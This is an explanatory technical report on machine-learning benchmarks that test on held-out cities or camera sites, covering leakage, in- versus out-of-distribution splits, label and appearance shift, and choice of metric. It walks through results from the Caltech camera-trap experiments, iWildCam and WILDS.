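# Benchmarks that train on some cities or sites and test on others

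## What it means to hold out a city or a site

A machine-learning benchmark is a collection of labelled examples with a rule for dividing them. Researchers fit a model to one part, the training set, and score it on another, the test set. Many benchmarks pool examples from different places, such as photographs of street trees from several cities or of wild animals from several hundred automatic cameras. Their designers must decide whether the test examples should come from the same places as the training examples or from places left out of the training set. The same model can score very differently depending on this choice.

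A hypothetical classifier takes a street photograph and outputs the genus of the tree in it, such as maple, oak or palm. Its makers have 100,000 labelled photographs, 20,000 from each of five cities, A to E. A passing camera car photographed each tree three times from slightly different spots. *The Auto Arborist Dataset* (Beery, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which covers 23 North American cities, likewise matches each tree to as many as three street-level images.

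Suppose the makers shuffle all the photographs and put 80,000 in the training set and 20,000 in the test set. For any test photograph, two others show the same tree, and each had an 80% chance of landing in the training set. The chance that neither did is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so for about 96% of the test photographs, the training set contains another view of the same tree with the same garden wall behind it. The classifier may answer correctly because it has learned what maples look like or because it has learned that this wall goes with the label "maple", and the score would be the same in both cases. Keeping all three photographs of a tree on one side of the split prevents this overlap, but neighbouring trees can still end up on opposite sides, and they are often of the same genus and stand in the same light against the same row of houses.

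Now suppose the makers train only on A, B and C, and keep D and E back. No wall in E appears in the training set, and E may have wider streets, longer winters and different trees. A score in E is evidence of how the classifier would perform in a city with no labelled photographs of its own, which is often the city that most needs it. But E is only one city, and the score in another might be quite different.

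### Leakage

Near-copies of training data in a test set inflate the score, and researchers call this leakage. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) describes a check that turns every image into a vector with a pretrained network, then finds the closest training image for each validation image. A pair counts as near-duplicates if its cosine similarity is above 0.95 (1 means that the two vectors point the same way). Camera traps, the automatic cameras that ecologists leave in the field to photograph passing animals, produce many near-duplicates. *Best Practices for Managing and Publishing Camera Trap Data* (Reyserhove, Norton and Desmet, 2023) lists as a common setting a series of shots for each trigger, for example ten images one second apart. If a designer randomly splits individual frames between the training and test sets, almost every test frame will have another frame from the same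 series in the training set.

Leakage can occur even without duplicates, because places near each other tend to be alike. *CITYREP* (2026), a benchmark for numerical representations of urban areas, argues that random splits within a city reward interpolation among nearby samples, while users want predictions for areas without labels. It instead lays a ten-by-ten grid over each city and assigns whole blocks to training, validation or testing. Two samples on either side of a block boundary are still neighbours, as *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) points out for hyperspectral images (images that record many narrow bands of light), and the usual remedy is to discard the samples in a buffer strip along the boundary. Holding out an entire city usually provides a wide buffer without discarding samples, but two adjoining municipalities can count as two cities and share a street.

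A random split still suits some purposes. *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability* (2026), a study of camera data for judging where farm machines can drive, distinguishes accuracy over an already sampled region from transfer to an unseen site. It cites earlier work that found that blocked validation grossly underestimates map accuracy over a sampled region. If city A has labelled a scattered half of its trees and wants labels for the other half, a random split by tree closely matches that task, and the city would learn little from a test in E.

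### Sites, deployments and the names of the tests

A site here is a place that a benchmark treats as one unit when it splits its data. For the imagined classifier, a site is a city, but in other benchmarks it may be a camera location or a country. The choice of unit matters because if the classifier's makers had used neighbourhoods as sites, they could have reported a test "at unseen sites" that was only two streets away from the training trees.

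All labelled data available for training, from however many sites, make up the training pool. A held-out site contributes nothing to it. In the example the pool comes from A, B and C, and the makers need three further sets of photographs:

- The in-distribution (ID) test uses new photographs from A, B and C. "New" should mean more than "not used in training", for the reasons above. Beery and colleagues divide each city geographically, usually by latitude or longitude, so that a model cannot profit from backgrounds it has already met.
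- The out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses photographs from E, a held-out site.
- The OOD validation set uses photographs from D, another held-out site. The makers consult it when they choose settings such as how long to train.

The makers use D to choose the model's settings. If they chose them by the score in A, B and C, they would favour settings that suit familiar cities. If they used the score in E, they would be tuning the model to the final test, and E would no longer stand in for an unknown city. The ID-OOD gap is the ID score minus the OOD score.

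Machine learning researchers and ecologists use the word "deployment" differently. In machine learning, it is the particular setting where a model will be used. *DataS^3* (Hulkund, Maalouf and colleagues, 2025) gives a specific hospital and a specific national park as examples, and a single city can be one too. In ecology, a deployment is one placement of a camera in space and time. By the definition of Reyserhove and colleagues, it ends when someone removes the camera, moves it or swaps its memory card, so one location can have many deployments. *An Open Standard for Camera Trap Data* (Forrester, O'Brien and colleagues, 2016) describes a camera whose battery fails for ten days, which results in two deployment identifiers but one location identifier. *Spatiotemporal Patterns of Five Sympatric Ungulates in the Tangjiahe National Nature Reserve* reports 792 deployments at 592 stations in the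 Chinese reserve. A benchmark that held out deployments in the ecologists' sense could therefore train and test on images of the same place, with the same background.

Calling a city "out-of-distribution" usually doesn't mean that anyone has measured how much it differs from the training cities. Hulkund and colleagues call a target city in-distribution if the pool holds some of its data and out-of-distribution if the pool holds none, and most benchmarks with held-out sites follow the same convention. Under this convention, E could be out-of-distribution and still closely resemble B. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) shows a similar problem on a large scale. It describes more than 700 tests, each built by leaving out every material of some kind, such as all those containing a given element. In most of them, the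 test materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. The same could happen with cities, so a held-out city's distance from the pool has to be measured separately.

Beery and colleagues are at least a partial exception. For each pair of cities, they add up the differences in each genus's share of the trees. If one city has 90% maples and 10% palms and another has 20% maples and 80% palms, the distance is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, on a scale from 0 to 2. This measures differences in which trees grow in each city, but not in what the trees look like.

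(A neighbouring field, OOD detection, uses the term in yet another way. There it mostly refers to inputs from classes that the model never learned, which the model ought to reject, as the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains.)

### Pooled data as a mixture of sites

A formula makes the difference between the kinds of test exact. It comes from Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten data sets with such splits. Each site d has its own distribution P_d, which gives the probability of drawing any particular combination of photograph and label there. The training data follow a weighted sum of these distributions, and so do the test data:

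P_train = Σ_d q_d^train · P_d

P_test = Σ_d q_d^test · P_d

The weight q_d is the share of the data that comes from site d, and the weights add up to 1. If half of the training photographs come from A, 30% from B and 20% from C, the training weights for A to E are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0. For a test in E alone, the test weights are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1.

In that case no site has a positive weight in both sums. Koh and colleagues call this problem domain generalization. The training and test sites are disjoint, and the usual aim is a low average error on the test sites. In subpopulation shift, every test site also occurs in training, and only the proportions change. Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of photographs in A, 80% in B and 50% in C. With the training weights, its accuracy is 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 79%. If the weights of A and C are swapped, it drops to 67%, although neither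 the classifier nor any city has changed. Because the average depends on the mix, researchers who study subpopulation shift typically look at accuracy on the worst site, here C with 50%. Some benchmarks combine the two problems, and the distinction can be unclear, for example when a test city has only a handful of photographs in the training pool.

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts the model to minimize the average loss over all training examples, regardless of which site each came from. The loss is a numerical penalty for wrong or unsure answers. This average is a weighted sum, with q_d multiplying the average loss at site d. Lowering the loss in A therefore reduces the overall average two and a half times as much as lowering it equally in C. The loss in E has weight zero, so any success the classifier has there comes from resemblances between E and the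 cities in the pool. Domain generalization is feasible only if some resemblance exists.

### Two kinds of shift, and scores that react to them

Beery and colleagues name two ways cities can differ that matter to a classifier, label shift and appearance shift. Label shift is a change between sites in how common each class is. For example, palms are frequent in Southern California and rarer in Canada. In the extreme case, the new city has trees of a genus that the pool lacks, and an ordinary classifier cannot name them. Appearance shift is a change in how members of the same class look. A maple may stand in front of brick in one city and stucco in another, and photographs from Edmonton are more likely to show bare branches than those from Los Angeles. If x is the photograph and y is its label, the distribution for site d factors as P_d(x, y) = P_d(y) · P_d(x | y). Label shift changes the first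 factor, appearance shift changes the second, and real cities usually differ in both.

How much label shift affects the result depends on the score. Suppose maples and palms are the only trees, and a classifier recognizes 90% of the maples and 30% of the palms. These percentages are its recall for each class. Its accuracy, the share of all trees it labels correctly, is the average of the two recalls weighted by how common the classes are. In a city with 90% maples, accuracy is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 30 = 84%. In a city with 20% maples, it is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 30 = 42%. If the first city were in the pool and the second held out, the ID-OOD gap would be 42 points, even though the recall for each class is the same in both cities.

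Class-averaged recall weights every class equally, however common it is, so the score is (90 + 30) / 2 = 60% in both cities. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection* (Opitz, 2024) calls this metric macro recall and describes it as the chance of a correct answer for a random item from a randomly chosen class. Class-averaged recall still changes with appearance shift, as it should. If the palms in a third city are young and the model recognizes only 20% of them, the score falls to 55%.

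Class-averaged recall is still not strictly comparable between cities with different tree classes, because it averages only over the classes present. A city without any palms would score 90%. Rare classes also make the score unstable. In a city with two palms, identifying one more palm correctly raises palm recall by 50 points and class-averaged recall by 25.

Some benchmarks use macro F1 instead, which also penalizes false alarms. Precision for palms is the share of the model's "palm" answers that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of a class's precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which is low whenever either is low, and macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes. As Opitz shows, macro F1 changes with the class shares because precision does, although people often choose it to treat all classes equally. Among 100 trees in the maple city, the classifier labels 81 maples and 3 palms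 correctly, calls 9 maples palms and calls 7 palms maples, so 81 of its 88 "maple" answers are right. In the palm city, 18 of 74 are right, because there are many more palms to mistake for maples.

| Score | City with 90% maples | City with 20% maples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 42% |
| Class-averaged recall | 60% | 60% |
| Macro F1, as the average of the classes' F1 | 59% | 42% |
| Macro F1, as the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall | 59% | 59% |

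The last row shows a second formula that is also called macro F1. It averages precision and recall over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The choice of formula makes no noticeable difference in the maple city, but the results are 17 points apart in the palm city, and Opitz cites a proof that the difference can reach 50 points. In the rest of this report, macro F1 means the average of the classes' F1 scores.

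## Caltech Camera Traps: known and unknown camera locations

Until 2018, researchers generally tested camera-trap image classifiers at the same locations that supplied the training images. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured how much this practice overstates performance at new locations. Using 57,864 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, they trained models on images from ten locations and compared the errors there with the errors at the other ten.

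### Why a fixed camera invites memorization

A camera trap takes a sequence of images when its sensor registers motion or heat, as Caltech's page for the data set explains. Because nobody aims the camera, the animal may be a blur in the dark, half hidden by a bush, or so close that only part of its body is in the frame. Wind or a passing car can also trigger the camera when no animal is there. The camera doesn't move, so the background changes little between images, apart from light, weather and season.

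Each location also has its own mix of species. If 80% of the animals at a camera facing a fallen log are raccoons, a model that predicts "raccoon" whenever the log is in the picture will be right 80% of the time there, even on new images. That rule doesn't help at a camera with no log, and it is usually wrong at one with a similar log where mostly bobcats pass.

### The split

Beery, Van Horn and Perona call the camera locations in the training pool "cis" and the held-out locations "trans". Each location counts as one site, so the cis test is in-distribution (ID) and the trans test is out-of-distribution (OOD).

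| Set | Locations | Images | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 known | 13,553 | Even |
| Cis validation | The same 10 | 3,484 | Even |
| Cis test | The same 10 | 15,827 | Odd |
| Trans validation | 1 unknown | 1,725 | All |
| Trans test | 9 other unknown | 23,275 | All |

Training and cis validation images come from the same days, but no sequence appears in both sets. The cis test images are separated from the training images by odd and even dates, so near-identical frames from the same sequence don't end up in both.

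The alternating days also make the cis test rather easy. A test day usually has training days on either side, so the model has examples from the same season, with the same vegetation and probably the same animals. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) points out that many real projects need reliable recognition at a fixed site over a long time, as seasons change and animals migrate. A model trained on last year's images from a camera could do worse on this year's than the cis score suggests. The ID-OOD gap here therefore compares new cameras with familiar ones tested under favourable conditions.

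### Errors in naming the species

The classifier was Inception-v3, an image network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. The researchers left out empty images, so it only had to choose among animal classes. It received the whole image in one experiment and, in another, only the rectangle that human annotators had drawn around the animal.

Biologists who cannot identify an animal in one frame often look at the next, so the researchers also scored whole sequences in two ways. The first labels the sequence with the model's most confident prediction from any frame. The second, the "oracle", counts a sequence as correct if the model is right on any of its frames. Since this requires knowing the true label, it only gives an upper limit on how much sequences could help.

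| Input | Use of the sequence | Error, known locations | Error, unknown locations | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | None | 19.1% | 41.0% | 115% |
| Whole image | Most confident frame | 17.7% | 34.5% | 95% |
| Whole image | Oracle | 14.9% | 28.7% | 92% |
| Cropped animal | None | 8.1% | 19.6% | 140% |
| Cropped animal | Most confident frame | 7.1% | 15.8% | 123% |
| Cropped animal | Oracle | 5.5% | 12.1% | 118% |

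On single whole images, the model made more than twice as many errors at unknown locations as at known ones. Cropping cut the gap from 22 percentage points to about 11, but it also cut the error at known locations by more than half, so the relative increase rose from 115% to 140%. With cropping, the model will misname far fewer animals at a new camera, but by the relative measure it copes no better with new places compared with old ones.

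Sequences helped more at unknown locations. Using the most confident frame in each sequence reduced whole-image error by 6.5 points at unknown locations and 1.4 points at known ones. Even with the oracle, error was almost twice as high at unknown locations as at known ones.

### Errors in finding the animal

The researchers also trained two detectors with different image networks. Both draw a box around each animal without naming its species. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the annotator's box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The detectors are scored by average precision, which summarizes how many boxes are correct as boxes are added in order of confidence, from highest to lowest. A perfect score is 100.

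| Use of the sequence | ResNet-101, known | ResNet-101, unknown | Inception-ResNet-v2, known | Inception-ResNet-v2, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 70.2 | 77.6 | 71.4 |
| Most confident frame | 84.8 | 80.1 | 86.2 | 85.4 |
| Oracle | 95.0 | 92.1 | 95.0 | 93.1 |

Without sequence information, the shortfall from a perfect score was about 30% larger at unknown locations than at known ones, compared with 115% larger for naming species in whole images. Using the most confident frame in each sequence, the second detector did almost equally well at known and unknown locations. One likely reason is that the detectors had a single class, "animal". The log that predicts raccoons doesn't help a detector find where the raccoon is in the image, and a change in the mix of species matters less when the detector doesn't have to name them.

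### What cropping cures

This difference suggests using a general detector to find the animal and a classifier to identify what is in the crop. Such two-stage systems were in wide use by 2026, according to *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of camera-trap models for British wildlife. In *To crop or not to crop*, Ahumada, Beery and colleagues (2024) found that cropping with a detector improved macro F1 by around 25% on a very large data set.

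Cropping removes most of the background, but it also enlarges the animal. When a whole image is shrunk to fit a network's small fixed input size, a distant mouse is reduced to a few pixels, but cropping first keeps it large enough to recognize. This helps at every camera, which would explain why cropping also reduced errors at known locations in the 2018 experiment.

*Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (Vyskočil and Picek, 2024) used the same data to compare whole images, crops from an automatic detector, and crops in which a segmentation model had erased the remaining background. For BEiT, one of the networks tested, accuracy on whole images was 84.4% at known locations and 54.4% at unknown ones. Cropping raised these figures to 89.6% and 75.2%, which shrank the gap from 30 points to about 14. Erasing the background as well lowered them to 87.3% and 70.8%, a gap of over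 16 points. Compared with crops alone, erasing the background also widened the gap slightly for a second network but narrowed it slightly for a third.

If leftover background were the main cause of the remaining gap, erasing it should have helped more consistently. However, the test is imperfect because the segmentation model failed on some infrared images and small animals, and it may have erased parts of the animals too. Cropping also can't remove other differences between cameras, which use either infrared light or a white flash, stand at different heights and angles, and photograph different species. In addition, the unknown locations in this comparison consist of only one camera, because Vyskočil and Picek used the validation sets.

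In their tests on whole images, ResNeXt-50 had the highest accuracy of nine networks at the known locations, 86.8%, and the lowest at the unknown one, 35.8%. A team that chose its network by validating only at known locations would therefore have picked the one that did worst at the unknown location. EfficientViT-L3 was 3.3 points less accurate than ResNeXt-50 at the known locations but almost 25 points more accurate at the unknown one.

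### More images, more cameras

Beery, Van Horn and Perona fitted lines to the errors for each species and estimated that about 500 training images of a species give the same level of error at known locations as about 10,000 give at unknown ones. Extra images from the same ten cameras mostly repeat the same ten backgrounds, whereas extra cameras add new backgrounds and make any given one a less useful clue to the species across the whole pool. The estimate does not separate the effect of more images from that of more cameras, since a species with many images has probably also appeared at more cameras.

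Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, added the data to DomainBed, a set of tests for methods meant to generalize to unseen sites. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) describes the DomainBed version, which keeps only the four locations with the most images, for a total of 24,788 images in ten classes. A model trains on three locations and is tested on the fourth, and this is repeated with each location held out. According to figures in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026), ERM with a ResNet-50 network averages 46.1% accuracy, but its accuracy ranges from 35.7% to 56.9% depending on the held-out camera, so a benchmark with only one held-out location could have produced either extreme.

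Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully tuned ERM matched or beat the specialized methods across their data sets. Small differences on the four cameras are also not very reliable. When *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* repeated two of the earlier measurements, ERM rose from 46.1% to 49.0% and overtook CORAL, a method that aligns the image features of different sites, which fell from 47.6% to 41.6%.

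Part of the accuracy gap between the original cis and trans tests does not depend on which cameras were in the training pool. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) tested CLIP, a general model that matches images with text, without training it on either group of cameras. CLIP scored 39.1% on the cis test and 34.7% on the trans test. Both groups were equally new to it, so the trans images must be harder or contain more of the species that CLIP recognizes badly. Training a small added component on the ten known locations raised the scores to 79.5% and 69.1%, which widened the gap from about 4.5 to about 10 points. Subtracting the first gap from the second would not isolate the effect of unfamiliar backgrounds, because a difference of a few points at 40% accuracy is not equivalent to the same difference at 80%, but unfamiliar backgrounds clearly do not account for all 10 points. The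 best model in the comparison, a version of CLIP adapted to wildlife images, reached 91.7% on the cis test and 84.5% on the trans test.

### The first iWildCam competitions

In 2018 the Caltech group turned the design into a public competition, iWildCam, on the contest site Kaggle. Beery, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2019), in *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset*, describe a simpler task on a larger collection: to decide whether an image contains an animal at all. Of 143 locations in the American Southwest, 70 supplied training images and 68 others the test. The validation set mixed a tenth of the data from the training locations with images from five new ones, so its overall score was neither an ID nor an OOD score. (Caltech's page gives a slightly different split for the released data, with 65 training, 10 validation and 65 test locations, and no location in more than one set.)

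The organizers' baseline classified 74.1% of the test images correctly, and the best of ten teams reached 93.4%. The winner, Stefan Schneider, combined five networks that worked at different image sizes. He also tried a method for removing the model's associations with location, but it did not improve the result. The high score fits the earlier finding that animal detection carries over to new cameras better than species identification does. But the competition had no separate test at known locations, so the ID-OOD gap can't be calculated from its results.

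The 2019 edition required models to identify species and tested them in a different region. Beery, Morris and Perona (2019), in *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset*, kept the images from the Southwest for training and used 153,730 images from 100 locations in Idaho for testing. The test set had eight classes: mountain lion, moose, wolf, black bear, pronghorn, elk, deer and "empty". Only mountain lion, deer and "empty" also occurred in the training images from the Southwest. A model trained only on those images would score zero on the other five classes, so its macro F1 over all eight could not exceed 3/8, or 0.375, even with perfect answers on the three shared classes.

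To fill this gap, the organizers allowed photographs from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post and identify plants and animals, and synthetic images from a Microsoft simulator. Competitors could also group the unlabelled test images by similarity or run a supplied animal detector on them, but could not label them by hand. These rules were looser than strict domain generalization, in which a model gets nothing from the test site before the test.

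The organizers' baseline, trained on images from the Southwest and from iNaturalist, had a macro F1 of 0.125 and an accuracy of 27.6%. Wu, Abuduweili and Tao (*Efficient Method for Categorize Animals in the Wild*, 2019) first cropped the animals with a detector and finished seventh of 336 teams, with a macro F1 of 0.228. Their attempt with whole images reached 0.132, but it used different networks, so cropping may not explain the whole difference.

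These scores are far below those of the cis/trans experiment, but they do not isolate the effect of distance, because the Idaho images also had new backgrounds, a different mix of species, and animals with no camera-trap images in the training data. The same problem applies to the experiments of Santamaria and colleagues, which covered an even longer distance. They trained CLIP's added component on a large set of labelled images from the Serengeti in Tanzania, where it reached 84.8% accuracy, and tested it on the cameras in the American Southwest. It scored 27.5% on the cis test and 16.2% on the trans test, both lower than CLIP had scored without the Serengeti training.

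Detecting animals was again easier to transfer to new places than identifying their species. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, ran a general detector on 4.8 million images from Idaho. Its average precision ranged from 0.885 to 0.988 depending on the region (the maximum is 1), although its training data included no camera-trap images with snow. To identify species, they began training a separate classifier on labels from Idaho rather than relying on the pooled data from elsewhere.

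*The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021) reports that the 2020 and 2021 editions of iWildCam kept the rule that no test camera contributes training images. Koh and colleagues built the camera-trap part of WILDS from the 2020 edition.

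## iWildCam in WILDS: species recognition on cameras never seen in training

The Caltech experiment trained on ten cameras in one region, and the DomainBed version on only three. A model trained on so few backgrounds has little chance to learn which parts of an image belong to the animal and which change with the camera. The WILDS camera-trap data include 243 training cameras in several countries. Many research groups have also used the same split, so their scores show how much the gap has narrowed over years of work.

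### The criteria for inclusion

Besides its ten data sets, WILDS provides public leaderboards and software that loads the data, applies fixed splits and computes the scores. Koh and colleagues looked for data that met three conditions. The split had to match a real use, such as running an existing model on newly installed cameras. The training data had to come from several sites and be labeled by site, so that a method could learn what varies between them. A model trained in the ordinary way had to do substantially worse on the shifted test than on an in-distribution test.

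WILDS includes only data sets with a performance gap, so it can't show how often held-out sites cause trouble. Koh and colleagues examined other data sets and left them out. Many of the shifts they tried in Yelp reviews, between users or over time, lowered scores only modestly. In records of police stops in New York, a model's performance differed greatly between places and racial groups, but training models specifically on the groups it did worst on didn't help, so the shift was not the cause.

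### The split

The camera-trap dataset in WILDS, iWildCam2020-WILDS, has 203,029 images from 323 cameras, all from a Wildlife Conservation Society collection. One of its 182 classes, which papers usually call species, is "empty" and covers about a third of the images. The most common animals are the ocellated turkey (8%), the great curassow (6%) and the impala (4%). The number of images per camera ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194. Some labels are wrong, partly because some ecologists give every image in a burst the same species label, even those taken after the animal has left.

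Koh and colleagues first assigned the cameras at random to training, OOD validation or OOD test. They then split the images from the training cameras by date, randomly assigning whole dates to training, ID validation or ID test. Images from the same burst always stay together.

| Set | Cameras | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 243 | 129,809 |
| ID validation | From the same 243, other days | 7,314 |
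| ID test | From the same 243, other days | 8,154 |
| OOD validation | 32 others | 14,961 |
| OOD test | 48 others | 42,791 |

Two further rules affect what the scores mean. Koh and colleagues moved all of a camera's images to training if it had too few dates to appear in all three ID sets. The ID test therefore covers only cameras that the model has seen on several other days. Since almost 90% of the images from the training cameras went into training, a test day will often fall between two training days, as in the Caltech data. Koh and colleagues also removed test images of any class missing from the training set. Every species in the test therefore has training examples, unlike the moose and wolves from Idaho in the 2019 competition.

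The held-out cameras were chosen at random, so Koh and colleagues expect them to be about as difficult as the training cameras and compare results on the two groups directly. Other WILDS data sets need a different comparison, which the next section explains.

The standard models receive whole images, one at a time. Koh and colleagues left out MegaDetector, a public animal detector, because its training images are not public and drawing boxes around animals is expensive. They welcome submissions that use it but list them separately. Cropping images to the animal halved the gap in the Caltech experiment, so an ecologist who crops first may face a smaller gap than the benchmark measures.

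### The first scores

For the baseline, Koh and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it with ERM. They averaged the results of three training runs.

| Set | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ID validation | 48.8 | 82.5% |
| ID test | 47.0 | 75.7% |
| OOD validation | 37.4 | 62.7% |
| OOD test | 31.0 | 71.6% |

The gap between the ID and OOD test sets is 16.0 points in macro F1 but only 4.1 points in accuracy. Koh and colleagues made macro F1 the main score because empty images and a few common animals dominate accuracy, while rare and endangered species are often the ones that most need monitoring. The larger gap in macro F1 suggests that the model loses most on the less common classes. Some of the difference between the two gaps may arise because macro F1 averages over the classes present in a test set, and the two sets don't contain exactly the same classes.

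Accuracy is also unstable across evaluation sets. The ID validation and ID test images come from the same cameras on different random days, yet accuracy differs by almost 7 points, a larger gap than between the ID and OOD test sets. Macro F1 was higher on the OOD validation cameras than on the OOD test cameras, but accuracy was almost 9 points lower, partly because the validation cameras took fewer empty images.

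Koh and colleagues say that cameras differ in lighting, angle, background, vegetation and colour. They suspect that the model also learns which species to expect at each camera. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2021) reports that no camera has more than 24 of the 182 classes and that half have fewer than five. A model that recognizes a camera from its background can therefore rule out most of the classes without using the animal's appearance.

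### Three methods that use camera labels

ERM does not use the record of which camera took each image. Koh and colleagues also tested three methods that do, hoping the model would learn not to rely on features peculiar to one camera.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, adds a penalty to the average loss when features from different cameras have different means or covariances. Features are the numbers that a network computes from an image just before it chooses a class, and a covariance measures how two features vary together. The penalty can suppress information about species as well as about cameras, because a camera that mostly photographs impalas should have different average features from one that mostly photographs turkeys.

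Invariant risk minimization (IRM) allows the features to differ between cameras but penalizes them if the best final classifier also differs. Suppose a fallen log goes with raccoons at one camera and with bobcats at another. The best classifier would count the log as evidence for raccoons at the first camera and for bobcats at the second, so IRM discourages the network from using it. A ringed tail is evidence for a raccoon at both cameras, so IRM doesn't penalize the network for using it.

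Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss at the worst camera:

minimize over models: max_d L_d

Here L_d is the average loss on images from camera d. Researchers developed the method for subpopulation shift, where a low worst-case loss is directly useful. But a low loss on the hardest training camera is weak evidence of a low loss on a new camera, and the training camera may be the hardest only because its images are blurred or wrongly labelled.

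| Method | Macro F1, ID | Macro F1, OOD | Gap | Accuracy, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | 71.6% |
| CORAL | 43.5 | 32.8 | 10.7 | 73.3% |
| IRM | 22.4 | 15.1 | 7.3 | 59.8% |
| Group DRO | 37.5 | 23.9 | 13.6 | 72.7% |

IRM has the smallest gap because it does badly at both known and new cameras, and it is by far the worst model. Koh and colleagues suspect that their estimate of its penalty is biased when a camera has few images. CORAL gained 1.8 points at new cameras and lost 3.5 at known ones, so its gap shrank mostly because its ID score fell.

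The comparison slightly favours ERM because Koh and colleagues chose the learning rate and similar settings for ERM and reused them for the other methods. For CORAL and IRM, they tuned only the penalty weight. The three other methods also drew equally often from every camera, so a camera with one image had as much influence on training as one with thousands. Their scores therefore mix the effect of this sampling with that of the methods themselves.

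Irie and colleagues suggest that the small number of species per camera could be a problem for all methods that group images by site. If a camera has recorded only three species, it is hard to tell which features of its images come from the camera and which come from those species.

### Unlabelled images from 3,215 more cameras

Ecologists have far more images than they can label. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduced WILDS 2.0, an update that added unlabelled data to eight of the ten data sets. According to the WILDS website, the labelled data and the scoring stayed the same, so earlier results remain comparable. For iWildCam, the update added about four times as many images as the data set already had, taken by 3,215 extra cameras, none of which are test cameras.

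Sagawa and colleagues tested six methods of three kinds:

- CORAL and DANN try to make the features of labelled and unlabelled images alike. DANN trains a second classifier to tell the two groups apart and penalizes features that make this easy.
- Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student let a model label the extra images and then train on its answers. The last two also alter the images, for example by changing colours, and train the model to give the same answer anyway.
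- SwAV first trains the network on the unlabelled images alone, by sorting them into clusters, and uses the species labels only afterwards.

| Training | Macro F1, ID | Macro F1, OOD |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.7 | 30.6 |
| ERM with altered images | 47.0 | 32.2 |
| CORAL | 40.5 | 27.9 |
| DANN | 48.5 | 31.9 |
| Pseudo-Label | 47.3 | 30.3 |
| FixMatch | 46.3 | 31.0 |
| Noisy Student | 47.5 | 32.1 |
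| SwAV | 47.3 | 29.0 |
| ERM with true labels for the extra images | 54.6 | 44.0 |

None of the six methods did better at new cameras than ERM with altered images, which used no unlabelled data. That baseline also nearly matched the 32.8 that CORAL reached in the original comparison, so CORAL's small lead there was about what ordinary training can gain from a routine technique.

The last row uses the extra images' labels, which were hidden from the other methods. With them, the OOD score rose by almost 12 points, and the gap shrank from 14.8 to 10.6, so the images contained useful information that the six methods failed to extract without labels. A model that confuses two species at unfamiliar cameras will make the same mistake when it labels the extra images, and training on those labels can reinforce it. Sagawa and colleagues point out that some of these methods had earlier succeeded when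 labelled and unlabelled images came from the same source, whereas here they came from different cameras.

The Caltech data left open whether a model needs more images or more cameras. The experiment with true labels only partly answers this, because both increased together. The ID score also rose by 7.6 points, so part of the benefit probably came from more examples of rare species. But the OOD score rose more, as we would expect if the variety of cameras also helped.

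Anyone who installs a new camera soon has unlabelled images from it, but the iWildCam experiment did not test whether these would help. Two other image datasets in WILDS, of tissue slides and satellite images, include unlabelled data from the test sites. Noisy Student and SwAV improved the OOD score on both.

### Choosing a model without seeing the test cameras

Researchers must choose a checkpoint, which is a version of the network saved during training, along with the learning rate and other settings, without looking at the test cameras. Koh and colleagues made these choices using the 32 OOD validation cameras. When they chose the settings by the ID validation score instead, the OOD test score was 29.8 rather than 31.0, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

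Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found the opposite in DomainBed, where choosing models on ID data led to better OOD scores. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of cameras may explain the disagreement. In DomainBed's camera-trap data, a held-out validation set would consist of a single camera, and a model that suits that camera may not suit another. iWildCam's OOD validation set has 32 cameras, so some of their peculiarities cancel out.

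Validation results can be misleading even with 32 cameras. Irie and colleagues repeated the ERM training but checked the model on the OOD validation cameras every 1,000 steps, whereas the official code checks it once per pass through the training images, or about every 8,000 steps. Checking more often was enough to raise the best validation macro F1 from 36.2 to 38.3. They then compared two ways of choosing a checkpoint from the same three training runs.

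| Checkpoint chosen by | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Validation macro F1 | Test macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on OOD validation cameras | 66.6% | 68.6% | 36.6 | 28.7 |
| Macro F1 on OOD validation cameras | 64.1% | 69.0% | 38.3 | 32.1 |

The checkpoints with the highest validation accuracy were 2.5 points ahead on the validation cameras but slightly behind on the test cameras. Irie and colleagues conclude that validation and test scores are only weakly correlated, which leaves developers without a reliable way to choose a checkpoint. They don't find this surprising, because the validation cameras differ from the test cameras as much as the training cameras do.

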